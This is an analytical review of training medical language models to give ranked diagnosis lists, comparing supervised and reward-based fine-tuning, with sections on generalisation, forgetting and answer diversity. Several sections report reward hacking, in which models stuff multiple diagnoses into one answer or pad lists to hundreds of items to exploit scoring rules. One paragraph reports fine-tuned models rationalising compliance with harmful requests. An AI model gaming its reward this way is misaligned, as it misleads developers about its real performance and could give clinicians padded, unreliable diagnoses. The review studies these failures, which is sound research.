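The table shows averages over the four benchmarks. List accuracy is the share of lists that contain the label at any position. All scores except those for multiple choice come from the judge.

| Training | Multiple choice | Short answer | List accuracy | List MRR | Items per list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 43.2% | 40.0% | 33.1% | 2.4 |
| SFT, multiple choice | 39.6% | 48.0% | 57.7% | 39.7% | 141.7 |
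| SFT, short answer | 37.7% | 46.6% | 51.2% | 38.9% | 13.9 |
| SFT, list | 10.7% | 1.2% | 48.9% | 41.9% | 2.5 |
| RFT, multiple choice | 39.3% | 46.3% | 40.1% | 33.0% | 2.3 |
| RFT, short answer | 36.8% | 25.2% | 3.6% | 2.8% | 3.0 |
| RFT, list, label anywhere | 22.4% | 19.0% | 56.6% | 40.3% | 5.9 |
| RFT, list, reciprocal rank | 18.2% | 21.9% | 61.6% | 44.9% | 17.0 |
| RFT, list, judge | 20.5% | 30.4% | 60.9% | 48.7% | 4.5 |

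RFT on lists produced better lists than SFT on lists. With the reciprocal rank reward, 61.6% of lists contained the label, compared with 48.9% after SFT. But the RFT lists were almost seven times as long, and the gap in MRR was only three points. When the model was rewarded for including the label anywhere in the list, MRR was slightly lower than after SFT.

The judge reward gave the best MRR with lists of fewer than five items, which is the strongest result for RFT in the table. This reward had an advantage because the judge that scored the test had also scored the model during training, using the same instructions.

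The two rewards based on text matching also taught the model the dataset's wording. After training with them, 21% to 22% of the model's lists contained an exact match for the label, up from 10% before training. SFT and the judge reward each raised this to only 15%.

Multiple-choice accuracy was practically the same after SFT and RFT, but the SFT model used about 2,700 tokens per question and the RFT model about 200. The SFT models had learned from the teacher to reason at length. A developer who cares about running costs would therefore prefer RFT here.

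### Which method copes better with other formats

Taveekitworachai and colleagues based their first conclusion largely on the list models. After SFT on lists, the model answered nearly every question with a list, even when the prompt asked for one answer in a box, so the scoring program found nothing to extract. The RFT models trained on lists scored 19% to 30% on short answers, far above the SFT model's 1.2%, and also did better on multiple choice.

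The 1.2% is a poor measure of what the SFT model knew. When the prompt did ask for a list, 48.9% of the model's lists contained the label, and the MRR was 41.9%. MRR gives a label below first place at most half credit, so the first item must have been right for 35% to 42% of the questions. A program that took only the first item would probably have recovered most of the lost short answers.

The list-trained RFT models scored 19% to 30% on short-answer questions, compared with 43% for the untrained model. They had lost 30% to 56% of their original short-answer accuracy through training on lists. On multiple choice, they beat the untrained model's 13.4%, but that score was low mainly because of the prompt. When asked to reason first, the untrained model scored 31.2%, more than any of the three list-trained RFT models.

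SFT worked better than RFT with the other two training formats. After training on short answers, the SFT model scored 46.6% on short answers and 51.2% on lists, while the RFT model scored 25.2% on short answers and 3.6% on lists. After training on multiple choice, the two models had similar scores on short answers, but the SFT model scored 57.7% on lists and the RFT model scored 40.1%, which was no improvement over its list accuracy before RFT.

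Long lists inflated the SFT model's 57.7% list accuracy. Its lists averaged 142 items, starting with varied diagnoses and then becoming repetitive. The model handled a new format well, but its results dropped when the prompt changed. When asked to reason first, it wrote lists averaging 1.5 items, and its list accuracy fell to 35.9%. Its MRR, which long lists inflate less, fell from 39.7% to 34.7%, still slightly above the RFT model's 33.0%.

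The results of RFT also depended on the prompt. When the researchers repeated the list training without the instruction to reason first, short-answer accuracy was 44.5% with the reward for having the label anywhere in the list and 46.2% with the reciprocal-rank reward. Both are slightly better than the untrained model, so rewarding lists does not by itself destroy the ability to give short answers. Replacing the judge also changed the short-answer score a lot.

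The loss did not occur in other models either. Taveekitworachai and colleagues trained five more models with RFT on lists: two smaller Qwen models, the general reasoning model OpenThinker3, and two medical models, m1 and AlphaMed. Short-answer accuracy rose in all five under both rewards. For m1, it rose from 39.0% to 43.9% with one reward and to 45.4% with the other. These runs support the first version's conclusion better than its main comparison does, but the five models were not also trained with SFT, so the runs don't show that SFT would have done worse.

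A repeated training run suggests caution about small differences. An appendix reports a second run of the 7-billion-parameter model with the reciprocal rank reward, apparently trained in the same way. List accuracy was 55.0% in the second run, compared with 61.6% in the first, and short-answer accuracy was 34.6%, compared with 21.9%. These gaps are as large as most of the differences between the three list rewards, and the study reports only one run for each main result.

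The second is AlphaMed, which also started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and was trained with RFT on the same multiple-choice questions. It scores 9.5% on short answers, compared with 46.3% for the RFT model in the table. AlphaMed trained for about twice as long and had no reward for using the reasoning tags, but when the researchers made each of these changes to their own model, its short-answer accuracy barely changed. Something else in the training set-up must account for the 37-point gap.

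### Several answers in one box

The short-answer reward at least partly explains the worst result in the table, a fall in short-answer accuracy from 43.2% to 25.2%. The reward checked whether the label's text appeared anywhere in the answer. For the breathless patient, "pneumonia, heart failure or COPD" would have earned the full reward whichever of the three the hospital had recorded. Taveekitworachai and colleagues found many cases where the trained model had put several answers in the box meant for one, which the judge in the test counted as wrong.

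They think the same habit ruined the model's lists, because single items often contained several answers. The list lengths suggest a simpler explanation for most of the damage, which is that only about one response in ten contained a valid list. Valid lists averaged 3.0 items, but the average was only 0.29 when responses without a valid list counted as zero.

When trained without the reasoning instruction, the model wrote normal lists of 3.5 items with an accuracy of 49.9%, but it still scored only 24.8% on short answers. The missing lists therefore came from the combination of prompt and reward, while the packed answers came from the reward, as expected, since its rule accepts them.

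Across all the RFT models in the study, those with a higher reward at the end of training did not tend to do better on the tests (the correlation was −0.27 and not statistically significant), so a developer who watched only the reward could not have told which models would test well.

*Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (Tarek and Beheshti, 2025) describes two other exploits in medical question answering. Models gave the final answer without reasoning first, or used non-standard reasoning formats that took advantage of the reward. Tarek and Beheshti subtract a specific penalty for each, which works for exploits a developer has already seen. Requiring the whole answer to match the label could have prevented the packed answers more directly, but a correct answer in different words would then get no reward.

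### Lists of hundreds of items

When a model is rewarded for including the label anywhere in its list, extra items can only help. The main model made little use of this and wrote lists of about six items. Most of the other models' list lengths were more extreme. The accuracy and MRR columns below compare each model before and after training with this reward, and the last two columns give the average list length after training with each reward.

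| Starting model | List accuracy | List MRR | Items, label anywhere | Items, reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B parameters | 40.0% → 56.6% | 33.1% → 40.3% | 6 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 38.7% → 59.8% | 29.6% → 34.7% | 808 | 735 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 53.0% → 71.6% | 40.5% → 40.6% | 801 | 6 |
| OpenThinker3, 7B | 28.6% → 57.0% | 24.5% → 31.9% | 831 | 814 |
| m1, 7B | 50.0% → 66.3% | 36.6% → 37.1% | 773 | 719 |
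| AlphaMed, 7B | 19.3% → 57.3% | 14.3% → 44.2% | 5 | 5 |

Most of the longest lists probably ended only because the model reached its token limit. The responses averaged between 7,200 and 8,200 tokens, and the researchers had set the limit at 8,192.

List accuracy is almost useless for comparing such models. Taveekitworachai and colleagues note that Qwen3 4B became competitive with Gemini 2.5 Pro on this measure, scoring 71.6% against 68.5%. But Gemini's lists averaged 3.4 items, while Qwen3's averaged 801. Gemini's MRR was 58.9%, while Qwen3's was 40.6%, only 0.1 points from its score before training.

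Reward hacking explains only part of this behavior. In the lists of hundreds of items, the correct item was on average between fourth and ninth place, and the researchers suspect that the rest of each list was largely repetition. A repeated item adds nothing to either reward. With reciprocal rank, even a new diagnosis in 300th place would add at most 0.003.

Models also wrote very long lists without these rewards. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model wrote an average of 186 items when the prompt asked for reasoning first, and MedGemma 4B, a medical model from Google, wrote 483. SFT on multiple choice led to an average of 142. Models of this size seem to fall into loops when they write lists, perhaps because each new numbered line makes another one more likely. A reward with no length penalty does nothing to discourage this.

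The 17-item lists from the main model trained with the reciprocal-rank reward are a better example of exploitation. The items were varied, so each was a real guess at the label. That model had the highest list accuracy in the main comparison, but not the highest MRR.

The prompt also affected list length. Without the instruction to reason first, the main model's lists grew from 6 to 615 items under the reward for including the label anywhere in the list, but shrank from 17 to 10 under reciprocal rank.

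### A penalty for length

To stop the long lists, Taveekitworachai and colleagues multiplied the reward by

LP = max(0, 1 − λ(L − 1))

where L is the number of items and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.3, a list of one item keeps its full reward, and lists of two, three and four items keep 70%, 40% and 10%. Five or more items earn nothing.

In four of the models above, they first combined this penalty with the reward for having the label anywhere in the list. All four ended up with lists of 1.2 to 1.4 items. List accuracy fell by about half, for example from 66.3% to 33.2% for m1. They then varied λ in the main model, using reciprocal rank.

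| λ | Items per list | List accuracy | List MRR | Short answer | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 55.0% | 41.6% | 34.6% | 12.9% |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 36.0% | 33.4% | 47.2% | 37.7% |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 28.6% | 27.7% | 48.3% | 33.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 26.0% | 26.0% | 46.3% | 37.8% |

Values of 0.7 and 0.9 gave much the same results as 0.5. Even the mildest penalty had nearly abolished lists, which follows from the formula. If the two likeliest diagnoses have probabilities p₁ and p₂, naming both earns (1 − λ)(p₁ + p₂/2) on average and naming only the first earns p₁. The second is worth adding only if

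p₂ / p₁ > 2λ / (1 − λ)

The second diagnosis must be at least 22% as likely as the first with λ = 0.1, and at least 86% as likely with λ = 0.3. From λ = 1/3 upwards it would have to be more likely than the first, which is impossible if the model has ranked them correctly. With most of the λ values in this experiment, the model could therefore only learn to give one answer.

A much smaller penalty would have been a fairer test. With λ = 0.02, the best list for the patient with a 50% chance of heart failure, 30% of pneumonia and 15% of a COPD flare-up names all three and leaves out the seven rare conditions, while a list of more than fifty items earns nothing. The researchers describe their linear penalty as a first step, and nobody has yet shown how a gentler one would perform on this task.

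Length was not the only problem. A one-item list is in effect a short answer, so the two formats should score similarly. But with λ = 0.5, the same model scored 26.0% with lists and 46.3% with short answers. Its list responses were 10 tokens long, which leaves no room for reasoning, while its short-answer responses were 139 tokens long. This resembles the first exploit that Tarek and Beheshti describe, an answer with no reasoning before it. Missing reasoning cannot be the full explanation, because with λ = 0.1 the list responses were 127 tokens long and still scored 11 points below the short answers.

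The penalty did make RFT on lists much less brittle than when the reward encouraged long lists. With any value of λ above zero, short-answer accuracy was higher than in the untrained model, and multiple-choice accuracy was between 34% and 38%. But the model also effectively stopped writing lists.

### Multiple choice before lists, or alongside them

Taveekitworachai and colleagues propose another remedy, a curriculum that applies RFT first to multiple choice and then to lists. Their evidence comes from AlphaMed, a model already trained with RFT on multiple choice. After further training on lists, its list accuracy rose from 19.3% to 57.3%, and it did not produce hundreds of items. Its multiple-choice accuracy fell only from 40.5% to 38.4%.

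One model is weak evidence for this. When the researchers trained AlphaMed's starting point, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, directly on lists with the same prompt, its lists also stayed short, so the multiple-choice stage may have made no difference. And the responses behind AlphaMed's five-item lists averaged 3,400 tokens when the reward accepted the label anywhere in the list, compared with 218 with the reciprocal-rank reward, so some of them probably had a lot of extra text outside the list.

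The m1 model has the same starting point as AlphaMed and also learned from medical multiple-choice questions, but through SFT on a larger model's reasoning. After RFT on lists, it wrote more than 700 items. If an early stage does stabilize later list training, it seems to matter whether that stage uses SFT or RFT. This is a guess that needs a proper experiment, because the two models came from different groups and differ in other ways too.

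Mixing multiple-choice and list questions worked better than the researchers suggest in their summary. They shuffled the two sets together and trained the main model for one pass instead of two.

| RFT on | Multiple choice | Short answer | List accuracy | List MRR | Items per list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice and lists, label anywhere | 39.7% | 46.9% | 61.5% | 41.9% | 10.4 |
| Multiple choice and lists, reciprocal rank | 40.0% | 47.9% | 57.3% | 43.8% | 4.9 |
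| Multiple choice and short answers | 12.8% | 32.0% | 41.2% | 34.2% | 2.8 |

The paper calls mixing not particularly effective because training on a single format usually does better in that format. The first two rows give little support for this. Both models match the best single-format RFT model on multiple choice and on short answers, although neither was trained on short answers. Neither has the short-answer problem seen in RFT models trained only on lists. On lists, the first model matches the best accuracy in the main table, and the second is about four points lower.

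Among the SFT models, only the one trained on multiple choice performs about as well across the three formats as the mixed model trained with reciprocal rank, but its lists have 142 items, compared with five for the mixed model. The comparison did not include an SFT model trained on a mixture of formats, which might have learned to write a list only when asked for one.

Training on a mix of multiple-choice and short-answer questions failed. The researchers blame the sparse short-answer reward, but the text match, which a model can exploit, may also have contributed, since short-answer accuracy was again well below the untrained model's.

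### The revised conclusion

The paper's first title was *Single Answer Is Not Enough*. In January 2026, the same six researchers renamed it *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* and changed its subject from how to make medical models write ranked lists to whether a model that answers a question correctly in one format still does so in another. They call this ability answer-format robustness, and it ranged from 35% to 100% across fifteen existing models.

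The revised abstract reverses the earlier conclusion about fine-tuning. It reports that SFT gives more stable behaviour across formats, while RFT is often more brittle, depending strongly on the reward design. It gives no scores for the fine-tuned models and does not explain the reversal.

The new question may account for much of the change. The first version also tested fifteen existing models in the same three formats, so the revision could be largely a new analysis of the same experiments. The older results for short-answer and multiple-choice training would support the new verdict, as would the wide differences between rewards. But the abstract says the two methods had matched training data. In the first version, SFT had fewer questions than RFT, so the researchers may have retrained some of the models.

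The older results for list training do not fit the new conclusion. The model trained with SFT on lists was the most brittle in the main comparison, scoring 48.9% on lists but 1.2% on short answers. Unless the revised experiments changed that result, SFT can be more stable only on average over the formats. The conclusion also depends on what "stable" means. After training on multiple choice, the RFT model's scores in the three formats are within seven points of each other. The SFT model's scores are spread over 18 points, but each is at least as high as the RFT model's score in the same format.

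The best-supported finding in both versions is that performance depends on reward design. With the same starting model and open-ended questions, short-answer accuracy ranged from 19% to 48% depending on the reward. That range is wider than the gap between SFT and RFT on multiple-choice questions in any format.

The group's own product, SCB 10X's *Typhoon-Si-Med-Thinking-4B*, is a 4-billion-parameter model trained with RFT to write ranked lists. The Thai company developed it with Siriraj Hospital in Bangkok. Its developers describe it as robust in all three formats, which is plausible because Qwen3 4B kept its accuracy on multiple choice and short answers after RFT on lists. According to The Story Thailand, the Typhoon model is at an early research stage and still needs testing with medical professionals.

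## Whether reward-based training generalises better than supervised training

In the medical experiments, the model trained by SFT on lists answered nearly every question with a list, even when the prompt asked for a single answer. This fits a slogan from early 2025, based on an experiment, that SFT memorises while reinforcement learning generalises. But later studies attribute much of SFT's failure to the training data, and some have matched reinforcement learning with SFT alone.

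People often conflate three questions in this debate: how well a model learns its training task, whether it can apply the skill to new cases (a reworded instruction, a harder problem, another subject), and whether it keeps its existing abilities. A method can do well on one and badly on another.

### The experiment behind the slogan

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses two tasks whose rules change between training and testing. In a card game, the model combines the values of four playing cards into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt states the rule each time. In a navigation task, the model follows directions through city streets. It trains with compass directions such as "northeast" but has to use relative ones such as "left" or "slightly right" in the test.

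Both tasks have a text version and an image version. In the image versions, the researchers also changed what the model sees, from black suits to red ones in one task and from New York to other cities in the other.

They first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model from Meta, with SFT. They then trained the resulting model further with either more SFT or reinforcement learning with PPO, using equal computation for each.

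| What changed in the test | Starting point | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values (text) | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values (images) | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Direction words (text) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Direction words (images) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card colour (images) | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City (images) | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

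The rows on direction words give accuracy on single steps. In every row, SFT lowered accuracy and reinforcement learning raised it. With new card values, though, reinforcement learning raised it by only three or four points, so more of the gap between the two methods came from SFT's loss.

During reinforcement learning, a checking program also commented on each answer, and the model could try again. A model writing a ranked list would not get this help. Reinforcement learning added 6.0 points under the new card values with up to ten rounds of checking, 3.0 with five rounds, and 0.5 with one.

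The success of reinforcement learning also depended on the SFT stage. Without SFT, the base model wrote long, unstructured answers and every run failed. After too much SFT, reinforcement learning could not restore accuracy under the new rule.

### What the supervised models had learned

A navigation model that gets 1.3% of steps right does worse than choosing at random from the few allowed moves. It probably picked the right moves but still gave them as compass directions. Lin and colleagues tested this kind of explanation directly. They repeated the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto targets using the commands up, down, left and right. At test time, the prompt renamed the commands, for example to 1, 2, 3 and 4. After SFT on bare answers, a Qwen model solved 98% of the original puzzles and none of the renamed ones.

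The researchers then ran a deliberately inconsistent test in which the prompt asked for numbers but the scoring program accepted only the old words. The model solved 93% of these puzzles. It could still plan its moves, but it ignored the part of the prompt that had never varied during training.

To remedy this, the researchers varied that part. For each training example, they drew four random words to serve as commands and explained them in the prompt. For harder puzzles, they added written reasoning to the reference answers. The table shows the Qwen model's results. The hardest puzzles have a larger grid and two boxes instead of one.

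| Training | Original puzzles | Renamed commands (three versions) | Hardest puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91% | 84–92% | 9% |
| SFT on reasoning | 100% | 22–80% | 28% |
| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 97–100% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 55–76% | 10% |

Training on varied prompts helped SFT models handle renamed commands but not harder problems, which required training on reasoning. In the card game, SFT with both varied prompts and reasoning also beat reinforcement learning on nearly every test. The exception was a Llama model given five cards instead of four, which solved 37% of problems after reinforcement learning and 23% after SFT.

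The comparison favours SFT in two ways. It includes no reinforcement learning run with varied prompts, and the written reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had first trained on each task by reinforcement learning. The SFT models therefore learned from the output of the method they were being compared with. The Llama model also solved only 43% of the original Sokoban puzzles after reinforcement learning. It had not learned the task, so its poor results on the new puzzles are weak evidence about transfer.

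### Data, training time and model size

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, studied how SFT performs when it is given as much data as reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve benchmarks in other subjects. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8.

SFT usually gets one correct solution per problem, whereas reinforcement learning here generated eight attempts. SFT scored 34.9 with one solution per problem from a larger model, Qwen3-14B, and 38.7 with solutions from the model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. When SFT used as many attempts as reinforcement learning, about 138,000, of which some 98,000 had wrong final answers, it scored 43.7 on the reinforcement-trained model's attempts and 44.4 on a mixture with 10% from Qwen3-14B.

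The 0.6-point lead over reinforcement learning is no larger than its standard error, and the researchers trained each model only once. With a second base model, the best mixture drew half its data from each source and scored 42.6, against 42.5 for reinforcement learning. SFT therefore matched reinforcement learning, but in both cases at least half of the SFT data came from a model already trained by reinforcement learning. With the same amount of data from Qwen3-14B alone, the first base model scored 36.7 and the second scored 39.7.

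On MMLU-Pro, a test with ten answer options, the model trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1%, when guessing would give about 10%. It did equally badly on a variant of the test. These two benchmarks account for about 70% of the gap in average score between this model and the one trained with reinforcement learning. The most likely cause of the low scores is that the model did not state its answers in the form the scoring program expected, as happened with the medical list models.

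Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found good transfer without any data from reinforcement learning on the same problems. They trained base models on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning from Qwen3-32B. After one epoch, a 14-billion-parameter model showed the usual evidence against SFT: it was much better at mathematics but had gained little elsewhere and was worse at following instructions. With further training, its scores in other subjects recovered and passed their starting level. After eight epochs, accuracy had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming and from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions.

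The result depended on the data and the model. Training on short, human-written solutions of mixed quality for the same problems lowered the programming score to 20.4%. A model with 1.7 billion parameters improved little or got worse on every benchmark, and it kept writing overlong answers. Ren and colleagues think small models copy the look of long reasoning without learning the procedure.

The two studies' results differ on repetition. With the number of training steps fixed, Ren and colleagues got better results from eight passes over 2,500 examples than from one pass over 20,000, while Hou and colleagues got better results from more distinct examples than from repeated ones. Much of the best data in Hou and colleagues' study came from a model closely related to the one being trained, so one pass may have been enough to learn it, whereas long reasoning by a different and larger model may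 take several.

Ren and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on the same problems, with the same number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks, and results on general abilities were mixed. They do not conclude that SFT is better in general, because the total computation differed and GRPO is sensitive to the reward. SFT also learned from a larger model.

The SFT on long reasoning that produced this transfer also made the models far more likely to comply with harmful requests. In 67% of its responses to such requests, the 14-billion-parameter model justified helping, for instance by calling the answer educational, and then complied, up from 6% before training. After SFT on the same solutions with the long reasoning removed, the rate was 31%.

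### Whether reinforcement learning adds or restores

In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy on the card game under the new card values throughout both stages of training.

| Model | Best point during SFT | End of SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.5% | 9.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |

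Accuracy under the new rule peaked early in SFT and then fell, while accuracy under the training rule kept rising. Reinforcement learning recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy in the Qwen model and, by these figures, three quarters of it in the Llama model, though the paper reports 85% for Llama. Neither model exceeded its earlier peak. Jin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly repairs damage from SFT and does not create new abilities.

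If that is right, the measured advantage of reinforcement learning depends on the starting point. When training starts from an SFT model already past its peak, reinforcement learning appears to produce generalisation that stopping SFT earlier would have largely achieved. The evidence is thin, however. The percentages fit a test of 234 problems, in which case the Qwen model's loss and recovery would amount to six problems. The navigation result for new cities is also hard to explain as repair, because reinforcement learning took that model from 16.7% to 77.8%, far above the 44.0% of the best earlier system.

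### Learning from one's own samples

The main proposed explanation for reinforcement learning's advantage is that it is *on-policy*, meaning the model learns from responses it has just written. SFT normally uses text from people or other models, which may be very different from what the model would write.

Suppose a model writes list A for the breathless patient with probability 0.20, list B with probability 0.10, and lists without pneumonia with probability 0.70. The reward is 1 for any list that contains pneumonia, as both A and B do. Of the many policies that earn the full reward, the one closest to the original model drops the lists without pneumonia and keeps the ratio between A and B, so A gets 2/3 and B gets 1/3. Its KL divergence from the original is −ln 0.30 = 1.2. SFT with B as the reference answer trains the model towards always writing B, which gives a divergence of −ln 0.10 =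 2.3. If the reference is a teacher's list that the original model would write once in ten thousand attempts, the divergence is 9.2.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove that, under simplifying conditions, policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest such policy, even without a KL penalty. They also found that a model's divergence from the original, measured on the new task, predicts how much it forgets. In a small image-recognition network the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and in language models 71%. (KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The proof uses one order, and the other predicted forgetting slightly better.)

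One experiment compared four methods on science questions to find out which part of reinforcement learning limits forgetting. Two methods trained the model on its own samples and two on fixed data, and one method in each pair also used wrong answers. Both methods that used the model's own samples caused little forgetting, with or without wrong answers, while both that used fixed data caused more.

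Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, measured forgetting on a wider set of tasks. They trained models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic, using answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for SFT. They then recorded the gain in accuracy on the trained task and the average loss of accuracy on other tasks, including mathematics and safety tests, where a negative loss means accuracy improved.

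| Model and training task | SFT: gain | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

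Both models learned instruction following better with SFT than with GRPO, but they forgot more with SFT in every row. Part of the forgetting under SFT came from a high learning rate. A rate ten times smaller reduced forgetting, but it also reduced learning, even with more epochs. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference in most cases. Plain REINFORCE also caused little forgetting, although it improved arithmetic much less than GRPO did.

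If a model's own samples protect it from forgetting, SFT on such samples should protect it too. Chen, Razin and colleagues found that SFT on correct answers the original model had written in advance still caused severe forgetting. When the current model wrote new answers at the start of each epoch, SFT matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting.

The failure of the fixed samples is a problem for the simplest version of the theory. Correct answers from the original model follow exactly the distribution of the closest perfect policy, so SFT on them should hardly change the model. The fixed samples probably failed because SFT uses only a few per prompt and trains the model towards certainty about those, as it does with single labels. Fresh samples would keep correcting this. Chen, Razin and colleagues also report that KL divergence did not always predict forgetting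 in their experiments.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that, with the right training data, SFT can cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning, or less. In the image task, the network had to classify a digit as odd or even, and any answer with the same parity as the digit counted as correct. SFT on labels calculated to be as close as possible to the original network's answers caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a reinforcement-trained network caused about as much. Forgetting thus seems to depend on which answers a model learns, and reinforcement learning is one practical way to find answers close to the model's own.

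This explanation is well supported for keeping old abilities but much less so for new cases. Ren and colleagues' models learned from another model's text and still improved at programming and science. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, offers a different explanation, which Hou and colleagues summarise as implicit filtering. GRPO learns only from prompts with mixed results, so it concentrates on problems of medium difficulty. Hou and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. When they removed the problems that the model had never solved during reinforcement learning, SFT transferred better to other subjects, even with a third less data.

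### Labelled tasks closer to ranked answers

Card games and box puzzles are very different from diagnosis. *Med-RLVR* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on medical multiple-choice questions, rewarding it for choosing the labelled option. On questions like those in training, the model did about as well as one trained with SFT, and on questions from elsewhere it did eight percentage points better. However, a multiple-choice label contains no reasoning, and in Lin and colleagues' experiments, SFT on answers without reasoning was the version that did badly on harder problems. In the medical comparison of answer formats, where SFT models learned from a teacher's reasoning, SFT and reward-based training led to practically the same multiple-choice accuracy.

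*RLSR* (2025) uses the same reference answers as SFT, but for reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses, and each earns a higher reward the closer its meaning is to the reference answer, as measured by comparing vector representations of the two texts. On AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge compares a model's responses with those of another model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model won 26.3% of comparisons after this training and 21.0% after SFT. SFT followed by RLSR reached 30.7%. Such a reward could give credit for synonyms, but it might fall only slightly when a list of diagnoses is in the wrong order.

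*ERank* (2025), a document reranker, comes closest to ranked lists. It scores each document separately, which is fast but gives the model no direct way to learn how a document compares with the rest. SFT first trains the model to write a whole-number score instead of a yes or no. Reinforcement learning then adds the comparison between documents by rewarding scores that put all the documents for a query in a good order. The two stages divide the work much as they did in film recommendation, where SFT served as a warm start. On BRIGHT, a search benchmark that requires reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter version reached an NDCG of 38.7% over the first ten results, and a 32-billion-parameter version reached 40.2%.

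### What to expect for ranked lists

Lin and colleagues' experiments suggest a simple fix for the medical SFT model that gave lists whatever the prompt asked for. Its training prompts always asked for a list, so training didn't teach it to respond to that part of the prompt. Training it on reference answers in several formats, with prompts that ask for one, three or five diagnoses, should teach it to follow the request. Nobody has tested this on the medical questions.

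The results on fresh samples suggest a compromise between the two methods for developers who want to keep a model's other abilities. The model writes several lists per patient, and the developer fine-tunes it on the lists that contain the label, repeating the process with new lists in each epoch. This is simpler than GRPO and avoids copying a teacher's style. However, the filter would accept even a list of a hundred diseases if it contained the label, so the model could be trained on poor answers.

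Learning from its own samples does not protect a model against a badly designed reward. The medical models trained by RFT on lists learned from their own samples, but with a prompt that asked for reasoning they still lost much of their short-answer accuracy. The theory predicts little forgetting in such a case, but it concerns the closest policy that earns the full reward. Real training can move well past that policy or settle on one that exploits the scoring rule.

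More importantly, almost all of these experiments score one final answer rather than a ranked list. In Hou and colleagues' mathematical model of training, reinforcement learning generalises because every correct answer to a question earns the reward, so the language model learns all of them equally. That argument no longer applies when each case has a single label. If the recorded diagnosis is pneumonia, heart failure earns no reward, however plausible it is. Heart failure may also be more common at the hospital using a diagnostic model than in the model's training data, which would change the best order of the same five diagnoses. None of these studies tested whether SFT or reinforcement learning handles that change better.

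## Training a model to give several different answers, with confidence in each

A model rewarded only for giving the recorded label scores best by always naming the most likely diagnosis, as the example of the hundred near-identical patients showed. This training removes the alternatives that a ranked list needs.

### How reinforcement learning loses alternatives

An early sign of the problem came from GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind model that supports each answer with a quotation from a web page. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) compared the model after SFT with the same model after further reinforcement learning. Human raters judged whether each version's answers to 115 factual questions were plausible and supported by the quotation. The rated answer was either the model's first or the best of 64, as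 chosen by a reward model.

| Training | First answer | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 50.4% | 80.0% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 74.8% |

Reinforcement learning helped when the model had one attempt and seemed to hurt when it had 64. The difference at 64 attempts was six questions, which is within the margin of error. On questions that called for longer explanations, reinforcement learning stayed ahead at every number of attempts. Menick and colleagues suggested that the model's answers had become less diverse, but also that its reinforcement learning had concentrated on the questions that called for longer explanations.

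D'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) measured diversity more directly in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*. They built a benchmark of tasks that have several valid solutions, such as coloring a graph, and for which a program can identify the solution a model found. They measured diversity as the probability that two correct responses to a problem contain different solutions. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on five kinds of task with three reinforcement learning methods, and diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with one of the methods, it did so for as few as 22.

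*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) found the same in mathematics, where GRPO lowered three measures of diversity among a Qwen model's correct solutions on all six benchmarks. The effect on pass@k can be small, though. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. Those pass@64 scores would match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the drop may be a single problem.

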